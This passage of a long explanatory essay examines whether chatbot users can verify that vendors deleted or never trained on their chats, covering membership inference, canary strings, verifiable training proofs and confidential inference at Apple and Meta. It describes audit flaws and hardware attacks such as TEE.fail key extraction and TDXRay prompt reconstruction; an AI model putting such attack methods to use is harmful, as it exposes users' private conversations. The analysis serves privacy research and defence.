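A looser privacy setting reduces accuracy less but gives a weaker guarantee. Ramesh and colleagues also fine-tuned an open model, GPT-J, on new articles about AI. Its share of correct claims was 37.7% without differential privacy and 33.8% with ε = 16. At that setting, the formal limit is a factor of e¹⁶, or almost 9 million, so it guarantees little, although the noise may still reduce leaks in practice.

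As a less demanding compromise, a vendor could train on the web in the ordinary way and apply differential privacy only when it fine-tunes on users' chats. Ramesh and colleagues found that private fine-tuning did not noticeably damage a model's existing knowledge. A vendor presumably wants to learn from chats how people ask for help, so it would lose little if the model missed rare facts such as a particular worker's bowel condition.

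*JAX-Privacy* (2026) reports that Google has used the technology internally to fine-tune models with several billion weights. That does not establish that Google trains on Gemini chats this way. The compromise would not help the doctor on the hospital website, whose details the model would already have learned without any such protection.

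## Can a user test whether their data was kept or used for training?

Suppose the office worker deletes the chat about the dispute and switches training off. No outside test can confirm that the vendor deleted the hospital letter. Tests for training use exist, but they need numbers that consumer assistants don't normally show, and they seldom give a clear answer about a single document.

### Why nobody can test deletion from outside

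If two vendors run identical models, and one erases a user's letter after 30 days while the other moves a copy to an archive that its assistant never reads, the user can't tell the vendors apart by questioning their assistants. Both assistants give the same replies, because a reply depends only on the model's weights and the text that the software sends to the model. In 2025, a court made OpenAI keep deleted chats in separate storage, and nothing in ChatGPT's replies could have revealed this.

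A user may find evidence that their data was kept or leaked, but can't prove that it wasn't. If the letter turns up in a leak or a court file, someone kept it. The worker could also put a new email address in the chat and use it nowhere else. A message to that address would suggest that someone had read or leaked the conversation, but getting no message wouldn't show that no one had.

Asking the chatbot is no better. Unless the vendor has connected it to the company's storage records, a reply such as "your file has been deleted" is only plausible text. Its answers about training are equally unreliable. If it mentions the worker's diagnosis, it may be using saved memory from earlier chats rather than training data. A formal access request under the GDPR is more useful, but the user has to rely on the vendor's own search.

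Outsiders can at least monitor the data that leaves the browser. *Tracking Conversations* (2026) reports what a range of chatbots' web pages disclosed about the prompt and the user when researchers typed "pregnancy test near me". The researchers looked at private modes as well as normal chats. This method can detect a web page that passes a health question to a tracking company, but it can't show what the vendor stores after the prompt reaches its server.

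### How a test for training works

Training changes the model, so it can leave evidence. Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a given text was in a model's training data. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) introduced it for models that sort records into categories, including some built with Google's and Amazon's commercial services. One of the paper's datasets came from hospital discharges, where learning that someone's record is included reveals that they were a patient.

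For a language model, the tester starts by giving the model the letter and reading off the probability it assigns to each token. The average of these, on a logarithmic scale, is the loss:

loss = −(1/*n*) × Σ log *p*(token *t*, given the tokens before it),

where *n* is the number of tokens. A lower loss means that the model predicts the text better. Training on the letter lowers its loss, but a letter full of stock phrases would have a low loss anyway. So the tester also measures the loss on similar letters that the model has never seen, and sets a threshold that only, say, 1% of them fall below. If the worker's letter falls below it too, the test classes the letter as training data.

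That 1% is the false-positive rate. The true-positive rate is the share of real training texts that the test catches at the same threshold. Researchers also report the AUC, which is the chance that the test rates a random training text as more like training data than a random unseen one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1.

Stronger tests compare the vendor's model with a reference model, which is a similar model trained without the letter. If both predict the letter equally well, it is probably just predictable. If only the vendor's model predicts it well, that is better evidence that the model was trained on it.

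### How well the tests work

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, found that five leading tests for whether a text was in the training data did little better than guessing on the open Pythia models. They traced the more promising early results on language models to a flaw in the experiments. The training texts were often older than the unseen ones, so a test could score well by detecting differences in date and topic.

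They gave two reasons for the weak results. Developers train large models on vast amounts of text and usually go through it only about once, so each document has little effect on the model. Unseen documents also share many phrases with training documents, which makes the two hard to tell apart. In unseen biomedical papers, an average of 41% of the seven-word sequences also appeared somewhere in the training data.

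Later researchers gave the tests much better conditions:

| Study | Model size | What the test used | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues (2024) | 160 million to 12 billion weights | Token probabilities; in one test, a reference model | Below 0.6, except on computer code |
| Hayes and colleagues (2025) | 10 million to 1 billion | 128 reference models | 0.55 to 0.70 in typical training |
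| Shi and colleagues (2026) | 1 to 32 billion | Mostly token probabilities | 0.68 for the best methods |
| Banaei and colleagues (2026) | 1 billion | A near-identical model trained without the texts | 0.77 |

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models to find out whether a test that needs far more computation would succeed where simpler ones had failed. The test did better than guessing, but bigger models were not consistently easier to test. The score was 0.699 for a model with 85 million weights and 0.553 for one with about 1 billion. Training repeatedly on the same data made more difference. The score for a 140-million-weight model rose from 0.573 after the first pass through the data to 0.797 after the tenth.

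They also found that a text can be detectable but still hard to extract. Of the 1,000 texts that the test ranked as most likely to be training data, 713 in fact were. Extracting even the easiest of those would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) has the most relevant results for the worker because it included real chatbot conversations. It used OLMo 2, a family of models whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the training data. On two sets of chats from the WildChat collection, the more effective tests averaged 0.62 and 0.50. Exercises written for mathematics datasets were far easier to detect, with averages of up to 0.90, so a high overall score may be a poor guide to how well a test works on chats.

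Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, came closest to an ideal test. They matched new documents in pairs and chose one from each pair at random. They then repeated a late stage of OLMo 2's training with the chosen documents, which numbered in the thousands, inserted into the data. They compared the result with the institute's own model, which had trained on the same data in the same order without the insertions.

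Training once on a document raised the probability of each of its tokens by about 2% on average, an effect that was unmistakable across thousands of pairs. But the model's predictions for documents it had never trained on also shifted, by different amounts, because it had trained on similar ones. With a single threshold for all documents, the test caught only 3.8% of the inserted ones at a 1% false-positive rate. An outsider would do worse, since nobody outside a commercial vendor has a copy of its model trained without one particular document.

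Short texts can be easier to detect. The test caught 52% of inserted posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange when it used a separate threshold for them. Chat messages are also short, so the overall figure may understate how often the test would catch some of them. But the 52% result also depended on the near-identical model, and the advantage shrank considerably after the training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

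Repetition again made detection much more likely. The test detected 6% of scientific papers after one exposure, 14% after two, 41% after four and 79% after eight. A medical history pasted into dozens of chats is therefore easier to detect in the training data than a letter uploaded once.

### What a positive result is worth

Suppose a test catches 5% of training texts and wrongly flags 1% of other texts, which is slightly better than the 3.8% result. Suppose also that 1% of the letters people want to check were in the training data. Out of 10,000 letters, 100 would be training data and 9,900 would not. The test would flag 5 of the 100 and 99 of the 9,900, so only 5 of the 104 flagged letters, or about 5%, would be training data.

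How much a positive result means depends heavily on how likely training was to begin with. If the worker had left training switched on and thought there was a 50% chance that the vendor had used the letter, a positive result would raise that to about 83%. But someone who has opted out and wants to catch the vendor breaking its promise starts with a much lower probability, so most positive results will be false.

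A negative result offers little reassurance, because the test misses 95 out of 100 training texts. In the example with a 1% starting chance, it lowers the chance that the vendor trained on the letter to 0.96%. A starting chance of 50% falls to 49%.

The test can also fail if the vendor edited the letter before training. Duan and colleagues changed a small fraction of the words in training texts, and the tests classed the altered versions as unseen with high confidence. Vendors that remove names and dates make the same kind of change. The test might therefore class the original letter as unseen even though the model had trained on the diagnosis and the full account of the dispute.

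### Why there is no fair comparison

These calculations assume that the tester knows the false-positive rate. Zhang, Das and colleagues argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) that nobody can know it for a commercial model. The worker would have to show how often a model not trained on the letter would give the same result. That would mean retraining the vendor's model without the letter, perhaps many times, using data and methods the vendor keeps secret.

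Testers therefore compare the text with other texts, but each kind of comparison has a problem. Letters written after the vendor collected its data cannot be in that data, but they may mention newer drugs or use a newer hospital template. Letters from just before and just after that date are more alike, but comparing them only tests a narrow period, and vendors' stated dates can be wrong. Unpublished drafts of the same document usually differ from the final version in style and completeness.

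Publication can also make the comparison misleading. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could equally well have called him Leo Osborne. A model that had never trained on the novels would still predict "Harry Potter" better, because the web is full of reviews and fan pages about him. The comparison would wrongly suggest that the developer had trained on the books. People don't discuss a private letter online in this way, but a model could still learn similar details from other sources. The worker may have described the same illness on a forum, and the hospital may have sent nearly the same letter to hundreds of patients.

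The argument applies to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, but not to the work of Banaei and colleagues, who knew OLMo 2's training data and chose the inserted documents at random. Someone suing OpenAI, Anthropic or Google would do better to seek the company's training records than to rely on a statistical test.

### Testing with a random string

Zhang and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that avoid the problem. One is extracting a long passage from the model word for word. Another is a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the choice of words, which a model can learn if enough of its training text carries it. They mention that a watermark was detected when as little as 5% of the training text carried it, but no single user could supply that much.

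The third is a canary, a meaningless string that the user plants in the data. It is the only one that an individual could try with a single chat. The worker generates 1,000 random strings, picks one at random to add to the letter before uploading the letter, and keeps the other 999 private. After the vendor releases a new model, the worker measures the model's loss on all 1,000 strings and ranks them from lowest to highest.

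If the vendor did not train on the letter, the worker's draw had no connection with the model, so the planted string has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking first. A first-place rank therefore gives a *p*-value of 0.001. More generally, a string the vendor did not train on has at most a *k*/*N* chance of ranking among the top *k* of *N*, so a place in the top ten would give *p* = 0.01. The other strings provide the fair comparison that ordinary documents lack, and the test does not require retraining the model.

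The guarantee holds only if the draw is truly random and the string appears nowhere else. The worker should also give someone a sealed record of the draw beforehand, or the vendor could say the worker picked the winning string afterwards. If 1,000 people ran this test on a vendor that had used none of their chats, one of them would probably see their string come first, so a *p*-value of 0.001 does not mean a 99.9% chance that the vendor trained on the letter.

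### Why a chat user can rarely run it

The biggest obstacle is that ranking the strings requires token probabilities, which consumer chat apps normally don't show. According to *Membership Inference Attacks Against In-Context Learning* (2024), every earlier membership test for large language models needed at least these probabilities. Researchers have since tried questioning the model instead. Shi and colleagues used two such methods, and both averaged 0.49, no better than guessing.

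*Have You Ever Seen Them?* (Zhu and Yang, 2026) describes a broader test that uses only text. The test gives a model a few clues about a person or other entity and uses the model's answers to judge whether its training data contained information about them. This might be useful to the doctor who signed the letter. But the information could have come from the hospital's website, so a positive result would not show that the vendor had trained on the worker's chat.

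Canaries can work without access to the model's probabilities when an assistant looks things up. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026) planted unique details on websites and asked chatbots about those sites. If a chatbot repeated a detail, some program had collected the page for it. This is not evidence of training, because the chatbot may have found the detail by searching the web. ChatGPT could similarly repeat a string saved in its memory, so the worker would have to run the test from an account that had never seen the string.

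A string that appears in one chat may also leave too faint a trace to detect. Planting it in many chats would strengthen the signal, but the vendor may delete it because it looks like gibberish or an identification number. The worker doesn't know when the vendor will use the chat, or in which model. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, documents inserted early on kept at most 21% of their initial effect by the end of that training stage. If the planted string ranks 400th, the vendor may never have used the letter, may have removed the string, or may be saving the chat for its next model.

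### Testing many documents at once

Dataset inference tests whether a model was trained on a whole collection of documents. Each document gives a weak signal, and combining the signals partly cancels out the random variation. In *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) conclude that membership tests work on large language models, but only with several documents.

Banaei and colleagues needed 13 matched pairs for an 80% chance of detecting training, at a 5% false-positive rate. When they replaced their near-identical model with an earlier published version of OLMo 2, they needed 87 pairs. The test is therefore more practical for a newspaper with thousands of articles than for a patient with a few letters.

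But combining documents does not remove a bias they all share, and adding more would only make a wrong answer look more certain. When the researchers tested groups of 13 scientific papers they had not inserted, using Stack Exchange posts as the comparison, the test wrongly classed the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time.

A consumer organisation could avoid this by combining canaries from many users. It might ask 1,000 volunteers to plant random strings, half with training switched on and half with it off. If the first group's strings tended to rank near the top, that would show the test could detect training. If the second group's strings then showed no such tendency, that would be real evidence that the vendor respects the setting, which no single user can get. The organisation would still need token probabilities from the vendor.

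### Proof from the vendor

The vendor has the training records, so it could in principle prove what it trained on. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes that the vendor give an auditor its training data, code and a series of saved copies of the model, called checkpoints. A model predicts a batch of data unusually well just after training on it, so the auditor can check whether each checkpoint shows this effect for the data the vendor says it used. The auditor also repeats some stretches of training to see whether the resulting weights match the vendor's.

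The new checks add about 1.3% to the computation needed for training, not counting the repeated stretches. The researchers tested the method on GPT-2 with 124 million weights and on Pythia models with up to 1 billion. Its drawback for private chats is that the auditor has to see them. The method also misses small additions to the data, such as one hospital letter among billions of documents.

Zero-knowledge proofs could keep the chats secret, because they let a company prove mathematically that it carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the data or weights involved. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is much harder to prove than a single answer, since it takes far more computation and each step builds on the last. The Kaizen system takes about 15 minutes to prove a single training step of a modest image-recognition model.

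Fine-tuning takes less computation to prove if it adjusts only a small set of added weights. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports that proving each step takes about 17 to 31 seconds, so 10,000 steps would take at least 47 hours. A laptop can check the finished proof in less than a fifth of a second. Another system, VeriLoRA, takes 122 to 249 seconds per step, according to *ReplayAudit* (2026).

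In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) avoid most of this overhead by giving up some mathematical certainty. Their software records a fingerprint of the weights and data at every training step and replays a random sample of steps to catch cheating. An outsider can then check whether a particular text was in the data. On a model with 2 billion weights, training took up to 19% longer. But the practical version assumes the trainer cannot tamper with a disguised program running on the trainer's own computer. Liu and Sharma also assume that outsiders have the finished model's weights, which users of ChatGPT or Claude do not have.

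A more limited proof might be enough for canaries. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves only a finished model's loss on texts that an auditor chooses, not how the model was trained. The vendor first commits to a set of weights, so it cannot alter the model after seeing the texts. In tests of the main calculations, a proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion.

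With this method, a vendor could give the worker a trustworthy ranking of the 1,000 strings without publishing its model. At 131 seconds each, the proofs would take about 36 hours, though the vendor could probably test several short strings together. Commercial models are far larger than 13 billion weights. The worker would also need assurance that the vendor had committed to the same model it offers to customers, and the vendor would have to agree to all this.

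### Proving that a letter was left out

To prove that it didn't train on the letter, a vendor has to account for every training step, from the first random weights to the model that customers use, whereas a single step is enough to prove that it did. The letter could have entered during the main training, a later round of fine-tuning or an experiment whose weights the vendor reused, so even one gap in the record leaves the vendor unable to prove that the letter wasn't used.

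A training log that looks complete may also be false. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) shows that a model's owner can construct a log that seems to prove the model wasn't trained on a particular record. Choi and colleagues try to prevent such forgeries by calculating the order of the training data from a digital fingerprint of the whole dataset. Changing even one character then produces a completely different order, which no longer matches the checkpoints. This makes it much harder to invent another dataset for a finished model, but it does not stop the vendor from secretly adding a few documents.

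*Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (2022) describes a way to give each user their own proof. The vendor keeps one list of fingerprints for its training data and another for deleted records. It proves that the two lists share no entries and that it updated the model using only the data on the training list. The user can then check that their record is on the deleted list.

However, a fingerprint identifies only an exact copy. If the vendor had replaced the worker's name with "the patient" before training, the edited letter would have a different fingerprint, and the vendor could truthfully prove that the original was not in the data. A useful proof would also have to cover edited versions, and somebody would have to decide how similar a text must be to count as one.

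## Can hardware show that a server keeps nothing?

No outside test can confirm that a vendor deleted the hospital letter. But a vendor can run its model on servers whose processors report which program they are running, and outsiders can study that program to see whether it could keep a copy. Apple has handled some AI requests this way since 2024, and in May 2026 Meta extended the approach, known as confidential inference, to an ordinary chatbot. This gives users much better evidence than a privacy policy does, but it is not proof, because auditors found serious flaws in Meta's system before launch and researchers have broken the protections of the underlying chips.

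### How confidential inference works

An ordinary chatbot's server decrypts the letter in memory that the vendor's administrators control. Confidential inference runs the decryption and the model inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor that isolates running code and data from the machine's operator. The processor encrypts the TEE's memory with keys that stay on the chip, so an administrator who copies that memory gets scrambled data. Graphics chips do most of the calculation for a large model, and Nvidia's recent ones also have a protected mode.

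Isolation would not protect the worker's privacy if the program inside the TEE saved every conversation, so the worker's phone has to check which program is running. As the server starts, the processor calculates a measurement of the software, which is a hash, or digital fingerprint, that changes if anyone alters the code. The processor puts the measurement in a report and signs it with a key derived from a secret that the manufacturer built into the chip. The phone can then check that the signature comes from a genuine chip. This procedure is called remote attestation.

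Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper last updated in October 2026, sets out what the report must contain. In simplified form it is

Sign(*M*, *H*(*K*), *H*(*n*, *L*)),

where Sign is the chip's signature, *H* is a hash function and *M* is the measurement. *K* is a public key that the TEE has just created. Only the TEE has the matching private key, so the encrypted connection has to end there. *n* is a random number that the phone sent a moment earlier, which stops an attacker from reusing an old report. *L* is evidence that the software appears in a transparency log, a public, append-only list of approved versions.

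Without the log, a vendor could write a version of the software that records chats and run it for just one person. If the phone accepts only software whose fingerprint is in the log, the vendor would have to publish that version's fingerprint where researchers could ask about it. If any check fails, the phone sends nothing. If they all pass, the phone and the TEE agree on temporary keys before the phone encrypts the letter and sends it. The TEE encrypts its reply so that only that phone can read it.

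The program should also be stateless, meaning it keeps nothing from one request to the next. According to Meta, its software has no database and discards the model's working data when each request ends, so the phone has to resend the whole conversation with every message. The hardware identifies the program but does not enforce statelessness. A person who examines the program can check that it has nowhere to save the letter.

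Even a well-protected fleet might contain one compromised server, and an attacker who controlled it would want the worker's requests sent there. Anonymous routing makes that difficult. The phone connects through a relay that another company runs, which can see the phone's internet address but cannot read the request. The vendor receives the request without the address. A token shows that the request comes from a genuine app without identifying the user. The vendor therefore assigns a server without knowing who is asking, so an attacker would have to compromise much of the system to be confident of getting a particular letter.

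### What the user still has to trust

The worker no longer has to trust every administrator at the vendor, but must trust the chip makers. Anyone with AMD's signing keys could make an ordinary computer pass for a TEE, and Meta does not try to counter collusion with its hardware suppliers. The relay also does not protect users if its operator shares their addresses with the vendor. heise online's *Writing Help*, which covers two audits of Meta's system, notes that users must trust Meta not to collude with Fastly, which runs the relay, or Cloudflare, which keeps the log.

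The vendor usually also writes the app that performs the checks. If Meta released a version of WhatsApp that skipped them, attestation would not protect anyone who installed it. Researchers can reverse-engineer the app and might notice, but an ordinary user would see no difference.

A valid attestation shows that the server is running a particular program, but someone still has to check that program for mistakes its developers missed. Even so, a single engineer with database access may be able to break a privacy policy in secret, whereas breaking a well-built system of this kind requires an unnoticed flaw, a physical attack or another company's help. The phone also repeats its checks with each new connection, while conventional certification relies on an auditor's occasional inspection.

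### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple's phones and computers run small AI models on the device and send harder requests to Private Cloud Compute (PCC). Until 2026, PCC ran only in Apple's data centres, on Apple's chips. In June, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that some of the work would move to Google Cloud, on machines with Intel processors and Nvidia graphics chips. Apple had built its new models using the technology behind Google's Gemini, and the most demanding jobs, such as complex reasoning, needed those machines.

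Apple kept its five requirements for PCC. The server must use a request only to answer it, then discard it ("stateless computation"). Technical limits, not staff rules, must enforce this ("enforceable guarantees"). Nobody may have special access to a running server, even to repair a fault ("no privileged runtime access"). An attacker must not be able to single out one user ("non-targetability"), and outside researchers must be able to check all this ("verifiable transparency"). Like Meta, Apple routes requests through a relay, according to *WhatsApp Launches Private Processing to Enable AI Features While Protecting Message Privacy*.

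The move gives Google physical possession of servers that process Apple users' requests. Apple treats Google's software as part of what researchers must be able to inspect, rather than relying on the TEE to keep it out. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) write in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that the two companies built an open-source version of the software that runs underneath the TEE. Apple's devices accept only PCC software that Apple has approved, so Google cannot substitute its own.

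Apple also keeps a tamper-evident ledger of every Google Cloud machine in the service, which makes it harder for someone to add a tampered one. Where a compromised component could leak users' data, attestation relies on at least two independent manufacturers, so someone who stole one manufacturer's keys would still fail the check.

Apple said it would phase in these protections during a preview over the summer of 2026. It also promised to publish all the binaries (the finished programs that the servers run) and to let researchers test live servers through its bug bounty programme, which pays people who report flaws.

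PCC covers Apple's own AI features. If the worker opens the ChatGPT app on an iPhone, the letter goes to OpenAI in the usual way.

Google announced a similar system, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. It runs Gemini models on Google's AI chips in a protected environment, and at first it supported a few features on Pixel phones, such as summaries of recordings. Ordinary chats in the Gemini app do not have this protection.

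### Meta's Private Processing and Incognito Chat

WhatsApp encrypts messages between users so that Meta cannot read them, but for years questions to the Meta AI assistant inside WhatsApp reached Meta in readable form. In 2025 Meta built Private Processing, which uses AMD processors and Nvidia graphics chips, to summarise unread messages and suggest wording. On 13 May 2026 Meta extended the system to whole conversations with the assistant. Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* (2026) describes the new mode, Incognito Chat, as one in which "no one — not even Meta — can read your conversations".

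At launch the mode handled only text, so the worker would have to paste in the letter's text instead of uploading a photograph. Closing the app or locking the phone ends the session and erases its context. In August, TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* (2026) reported that Meta was still rolling the feature out, so some users may not have it.

Web search is an exception to Meta's claim. When the model needs current information, it writes a search query, which the TEE sends in readable form to Meta's ordinary servers, and they pass it to a search company. Meta says it does not link the query to the user's identity. It limits each query to 100 characters and allows up to five per message, but 500 characters are enough to name an illness, an employer and a town. Christakis and Swire (2026) say in *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* that Meta never receives the readable text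 of an Incognito Chat, which is not quite right because of these queries. The worker can turn web search off beforehand and see each query afterwards.

Some technical data also leaves the TEE so that engineers can tell when a server fails. Meta exports error messages that match approved patterns, along with numerical measurements such as memory use. The filter is part of the measured software, so Meta cannot loosen it without changing the fingerprint.

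The two companies let outsiders inspect different things:

| Part of the system | Apple's PCC on Google Cloud (as announced in June 2026) | Meta's Private Processing (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that handle requests | All binaries to be public | Binaries available to eligible researchers |
| Software outside the TEE | Open source, and open to inspection | The design treats it as untrusted |
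| Models and their standing instructions | Not stated | Private; only fingerprints in the log |
| List of genuine machines | Append-only hardware ledger | Logged list of authorised processors |
| Testing | Live servers in a research mode | Researchers can run the binaries in near-production conditions |

Meta's secrecy about its models matters less than it may seem, because a model is a file of numbers and cannot open a connection by itself. But search queries are the one route by which users' words leave in readable form, and outsiders cannot inspect in advance the model and standing instructions that determine what those queries contain.

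Meta's log is also weaker than some others because it is a plain list that Cloudflare keeps, and outsiders depend on Cloudflare not to rewrite it. Many transparency logs instead use a mathematical structure that lets anyone detect a deleted or altered entry.

WhatsApp users can switch on a report of what their phone sent to Private Processing, with the attestation for each server involved. The report is off by default, and few people could interpret the technical part, but a researcher could, so it is useful if someone suspects a problem.

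### What the auditors found

Meta hired two security firms to examine Private Processing before launch. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 issues, eight of them rated high severity. The firm explains the most instructive ones in *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*.

One flaw involved settings that the server loaded after the processor had taken its measurement. A dishonest insider at Meta could have used them to make the server run extra code, such as code that copied every message elsewhere. The fingerprint would not have changed, so users' phones would have accepted the server as genuine. Meta now restricts what the settings may contain and blocks dangerous ones.

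Another flaw let an attacker reuse old reports. The phone did not yet send a fresh random number, so nothing tied a report to a particular connection. An attacker who broke into one TEE once and stole its report and keys could have set up a fake server anywhere and presented that report indefinitely. Meta fixed this by including the phone's random number in every report.

The auditors also found that the system did not check whether its graphics chips were genuine, and that it would trust an AMD processor outside Meta's data centres. Before launch, Meta fully fixed 16 of the 28 issues and partly fixed four. It did not fix the other eight, which Trail of Bits had rated low severity or informational, and gave a reason for each.

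One of the high-severity findings concerned outsiders' ability to check the software. If researchers can rebuild a program from its source code and get the same fingerprint, they know the code they read is the code the server runs. Otherwise they have to analyse the finished binary, which takes much longer and makes a hidden backdoor easier to miss. Trail of Bits writes that Meta has made progress but full reproducibility "remains challenging". Christakis and Swire therefore seem too generous in saying that Meta fixed all eight serious flaws before launch.

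The other firm, NCC Group, spent 115 person-days on the message-summary service. According to Christakis and Swire, it read the source code and confirmed that the service was stateless. This is much stronger evidence on retention than a help page. But NCC Group's *WhatsApp Message Summarization* (2025) and the Trail of Bits report both predate Incognito Chat, so neither covers later code, such as the part that writes search queries.

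Trail of Bits concluded that TEEs can support private AI if the engineers get hundreds of details right. That conclusion is fair, and it is also a reason for caution about any similar system that no outsider has examined. Attestation alone would not have exposed the flaw in the settings, because the fingerprint was correct.

### Was the public log working?

In May 2026 the security firm Secorizon looked at 40 namespaces, or sections, of the Cloudflare logs for Private Processing. Each numbered update is called an epoch, and the number rises by one each time Cloudflare signs a new entry. TechRepublic reports that 30 of the namespaces were still at their initial epoch and 10 had never started.

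This is hard to reconcile with Meta's description. The white paper says that Meta publishes a new list of withdrawn software every three hours and usually updates its basic server software every week. Sections in regular use should therefore have moved past their initial epoch within days. Some of the 40 sections may have been for tests or future products, but that would explain only part of the result if the active sections were also among them.

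As TechRepublic points out, the finding does not show that Meta could read anyone's chats. A phone checks Cloudflare's signature on the software's fingerprint, and that check could work even if the public log was incomplete. But the log is supposed to let outsiders notice a suspicious version, which they can't do if entries are missing. Meta does not appear to have responded publicly. The check of the log should be easy to repeat, because Cloudflare's *Epochs* explains how to query one.

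### Attacks on the chips

Everything described so far assumes that the chip can keep its keys secret. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) showed in *TEE.fail* that someone with physical access to a server can extract those keys. They placed a device between the processor and its memory to record the encrypted data passing through. Their equipment used second-hand parts and cost less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000.

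The attack works because these processors always encrypt the same data in the same memory location the same way, so an observer can recognise repeated values without decrypting them and gradually work out a secret key. The researchers recovered the key that an Intel processor uses for attestation, even though Intel's system rated the machine fully up to date. With that key they could forge reports for a computer that had no protection. They also passed off an attestation from somebody else's Nvidia chip as their own. On AMD's newest server processors, they extracted signing keys from a program inside a TEE.

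AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigation because physical attacks are outside what the product is meant to stop. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors with an update. The Hacker News' *New TEE.fail Side-Channel Attack* (2025) says there was no evidence of a real attack when the research came out in October 2025.

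The chip makers' answer is reasonable for a bank that rents a server and trusts the data centre's guards, but less satisfactory for confidential inference, which is supposed to protect users from the data centre's owner.

The best available defence is to accept attestations only from particular chips in known places. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) reports that Meta said its system would stop such an attacker from impersonating its servers, but did not dispute that the attack could extract secrets from an AMD TEE. Apple's hardware ledger and its second source of attestation should help in a similar way. An attacker would then have to tamper with a machine inside the data centre, which leaves corrupt insiders as the main danger. Because routing is anonymous, they would get whichever conversations reached that machine and could not easily choose the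 worker's.

Nvidia's H100 chip, which Private Processing uses, does not encrypt its memory or its high-speed links to other graphics chips. Meta says in its white paper that both are hard to tap because of the chip's packaging, the speed of the links and the lack of commercial equipment for the job. The history of TEE.fail suggests that such obstacles can become much cheaper to overcome.

*TDXRay*, by Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, describes an attack that needs no physical access. The attacker controls the software outside an Intel TEE, a situation the TEE is supposed to withstand. That software can't read the TEE's memory, but it can detect which parts the program is using. To turn a prompt into tokens, a program looks up each piece of text in a table, and the pattern of lookups depends on the words. From a single recording of this pattern, the researchers reconstructed prompts with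 an average similarity score of 91.5% for Meta's Llama 3.2 and 94.2% for Google's Gemma 3. A reconstruction that close would probably reveal the worker's diagnosis.

Engineers call such indirect leaks side channels, and Intel leaves it to developers of software for its TEEs to guard against them. To address this one, Hornetz and colleagues built a tokeniser whose memory use does not depend on the text, and found the loss of speed acceptable.

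Apple's servers at Google use the same Intel technology, but Apple also attests the software outside the TEE, so an attacker would have to get spying software past that check too. Meta treats the outside software as untrusted and therefore depends more on the TEE and the programs inside it. The *TDXRay* experiments did not cover AMD processors, but Trail of Bits had already warned that tokenisation in Private Processing might leak data in a similar way. It rated the issue informational, its lowest category, which looks too low after *TDXRay*.

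### The Sealed Mode proposal

Christakis proposed Sealed Mode two months before Meta launched Incognito Chat. Sealed Mode would keep intimate conversations out of training and advertising, and staff could read them only in narrowly defined cases and with the user's consent. Personalisation would stay within the mode, storage would be strictly limited, and encryption would support these rules to a degree that suited the product.

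Incognito Chat meets most of the proposal's requirements, according to Christakis and Swire, a privacy scholar at Georgia Tech. They infer some of this from the design. For example, Meta's documents don't discuss advertising, but they reason that Meta can't use chats it can't read to choose ads. They acknowledge that this holds only if no information about the chats leaves the TEE for that purpose. Neither tested Meta's system.

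OpenAI receives temporary ChatGPT conversations in readable form and stores them for a time, so a court was able to make it preserve them in 2025. If Private Processing works as Meta describes, Meta would have no stored conversations to preserve. A court might try to make Meta record future chats, but Meta would have to change the software, and the new version's fingerprint would have to appear in the log.

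Incognito Chat is stricter than Sealed Mode about memory. It keeps nothing between sessions, whereas Sealed Mode would allow a memory that the vendor could not use for anything else. Users may dislike this, since a worker whose dispute lasts for months would have to explain the illness and the warning each time. The phone could perhaps store such a memory and send the relevant parts with each request, as it already does within a session.

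Vendors also have commercial reasons to hesitate, since they would lose training material and advertising signals. Meta could still collect feedback when a user chooses to report a conversation. Christakis and Swire left open whether OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI would follow.

### If nobody can read the chats, who notices misuse?

A vendor that cannot read conversations can't send a threatening one to a reviewer or to the police. Some moderation can continue inside the TEE. The model can refuse a dangerous request, a classifier can block a reply, and the software can direct a suicidal user to a helpline or temporarily shut out someone who keeps making dangerous requests. Meta sets the rules but does not see when they apply. Its design also hides the size of the traffic between these programs, because that could reveal a classifier's result.

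These checks will miss some cases, such as a plot that a user presents as fiction or builds up over many messages. A stateless server also cannot connect today's question with last week's, which was Anthropic's reason for its 30-day rule. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing for business customers is one possible compromise.

OpenAI could consider calling the police before the Tumbler Ridge shooting only because it could read the attacker's conversations. That access is also why people could criticise its decision afterwards. If the attacker had used Incognito Chat, there would have been nothing to refer to the police and little for investigators to examine.

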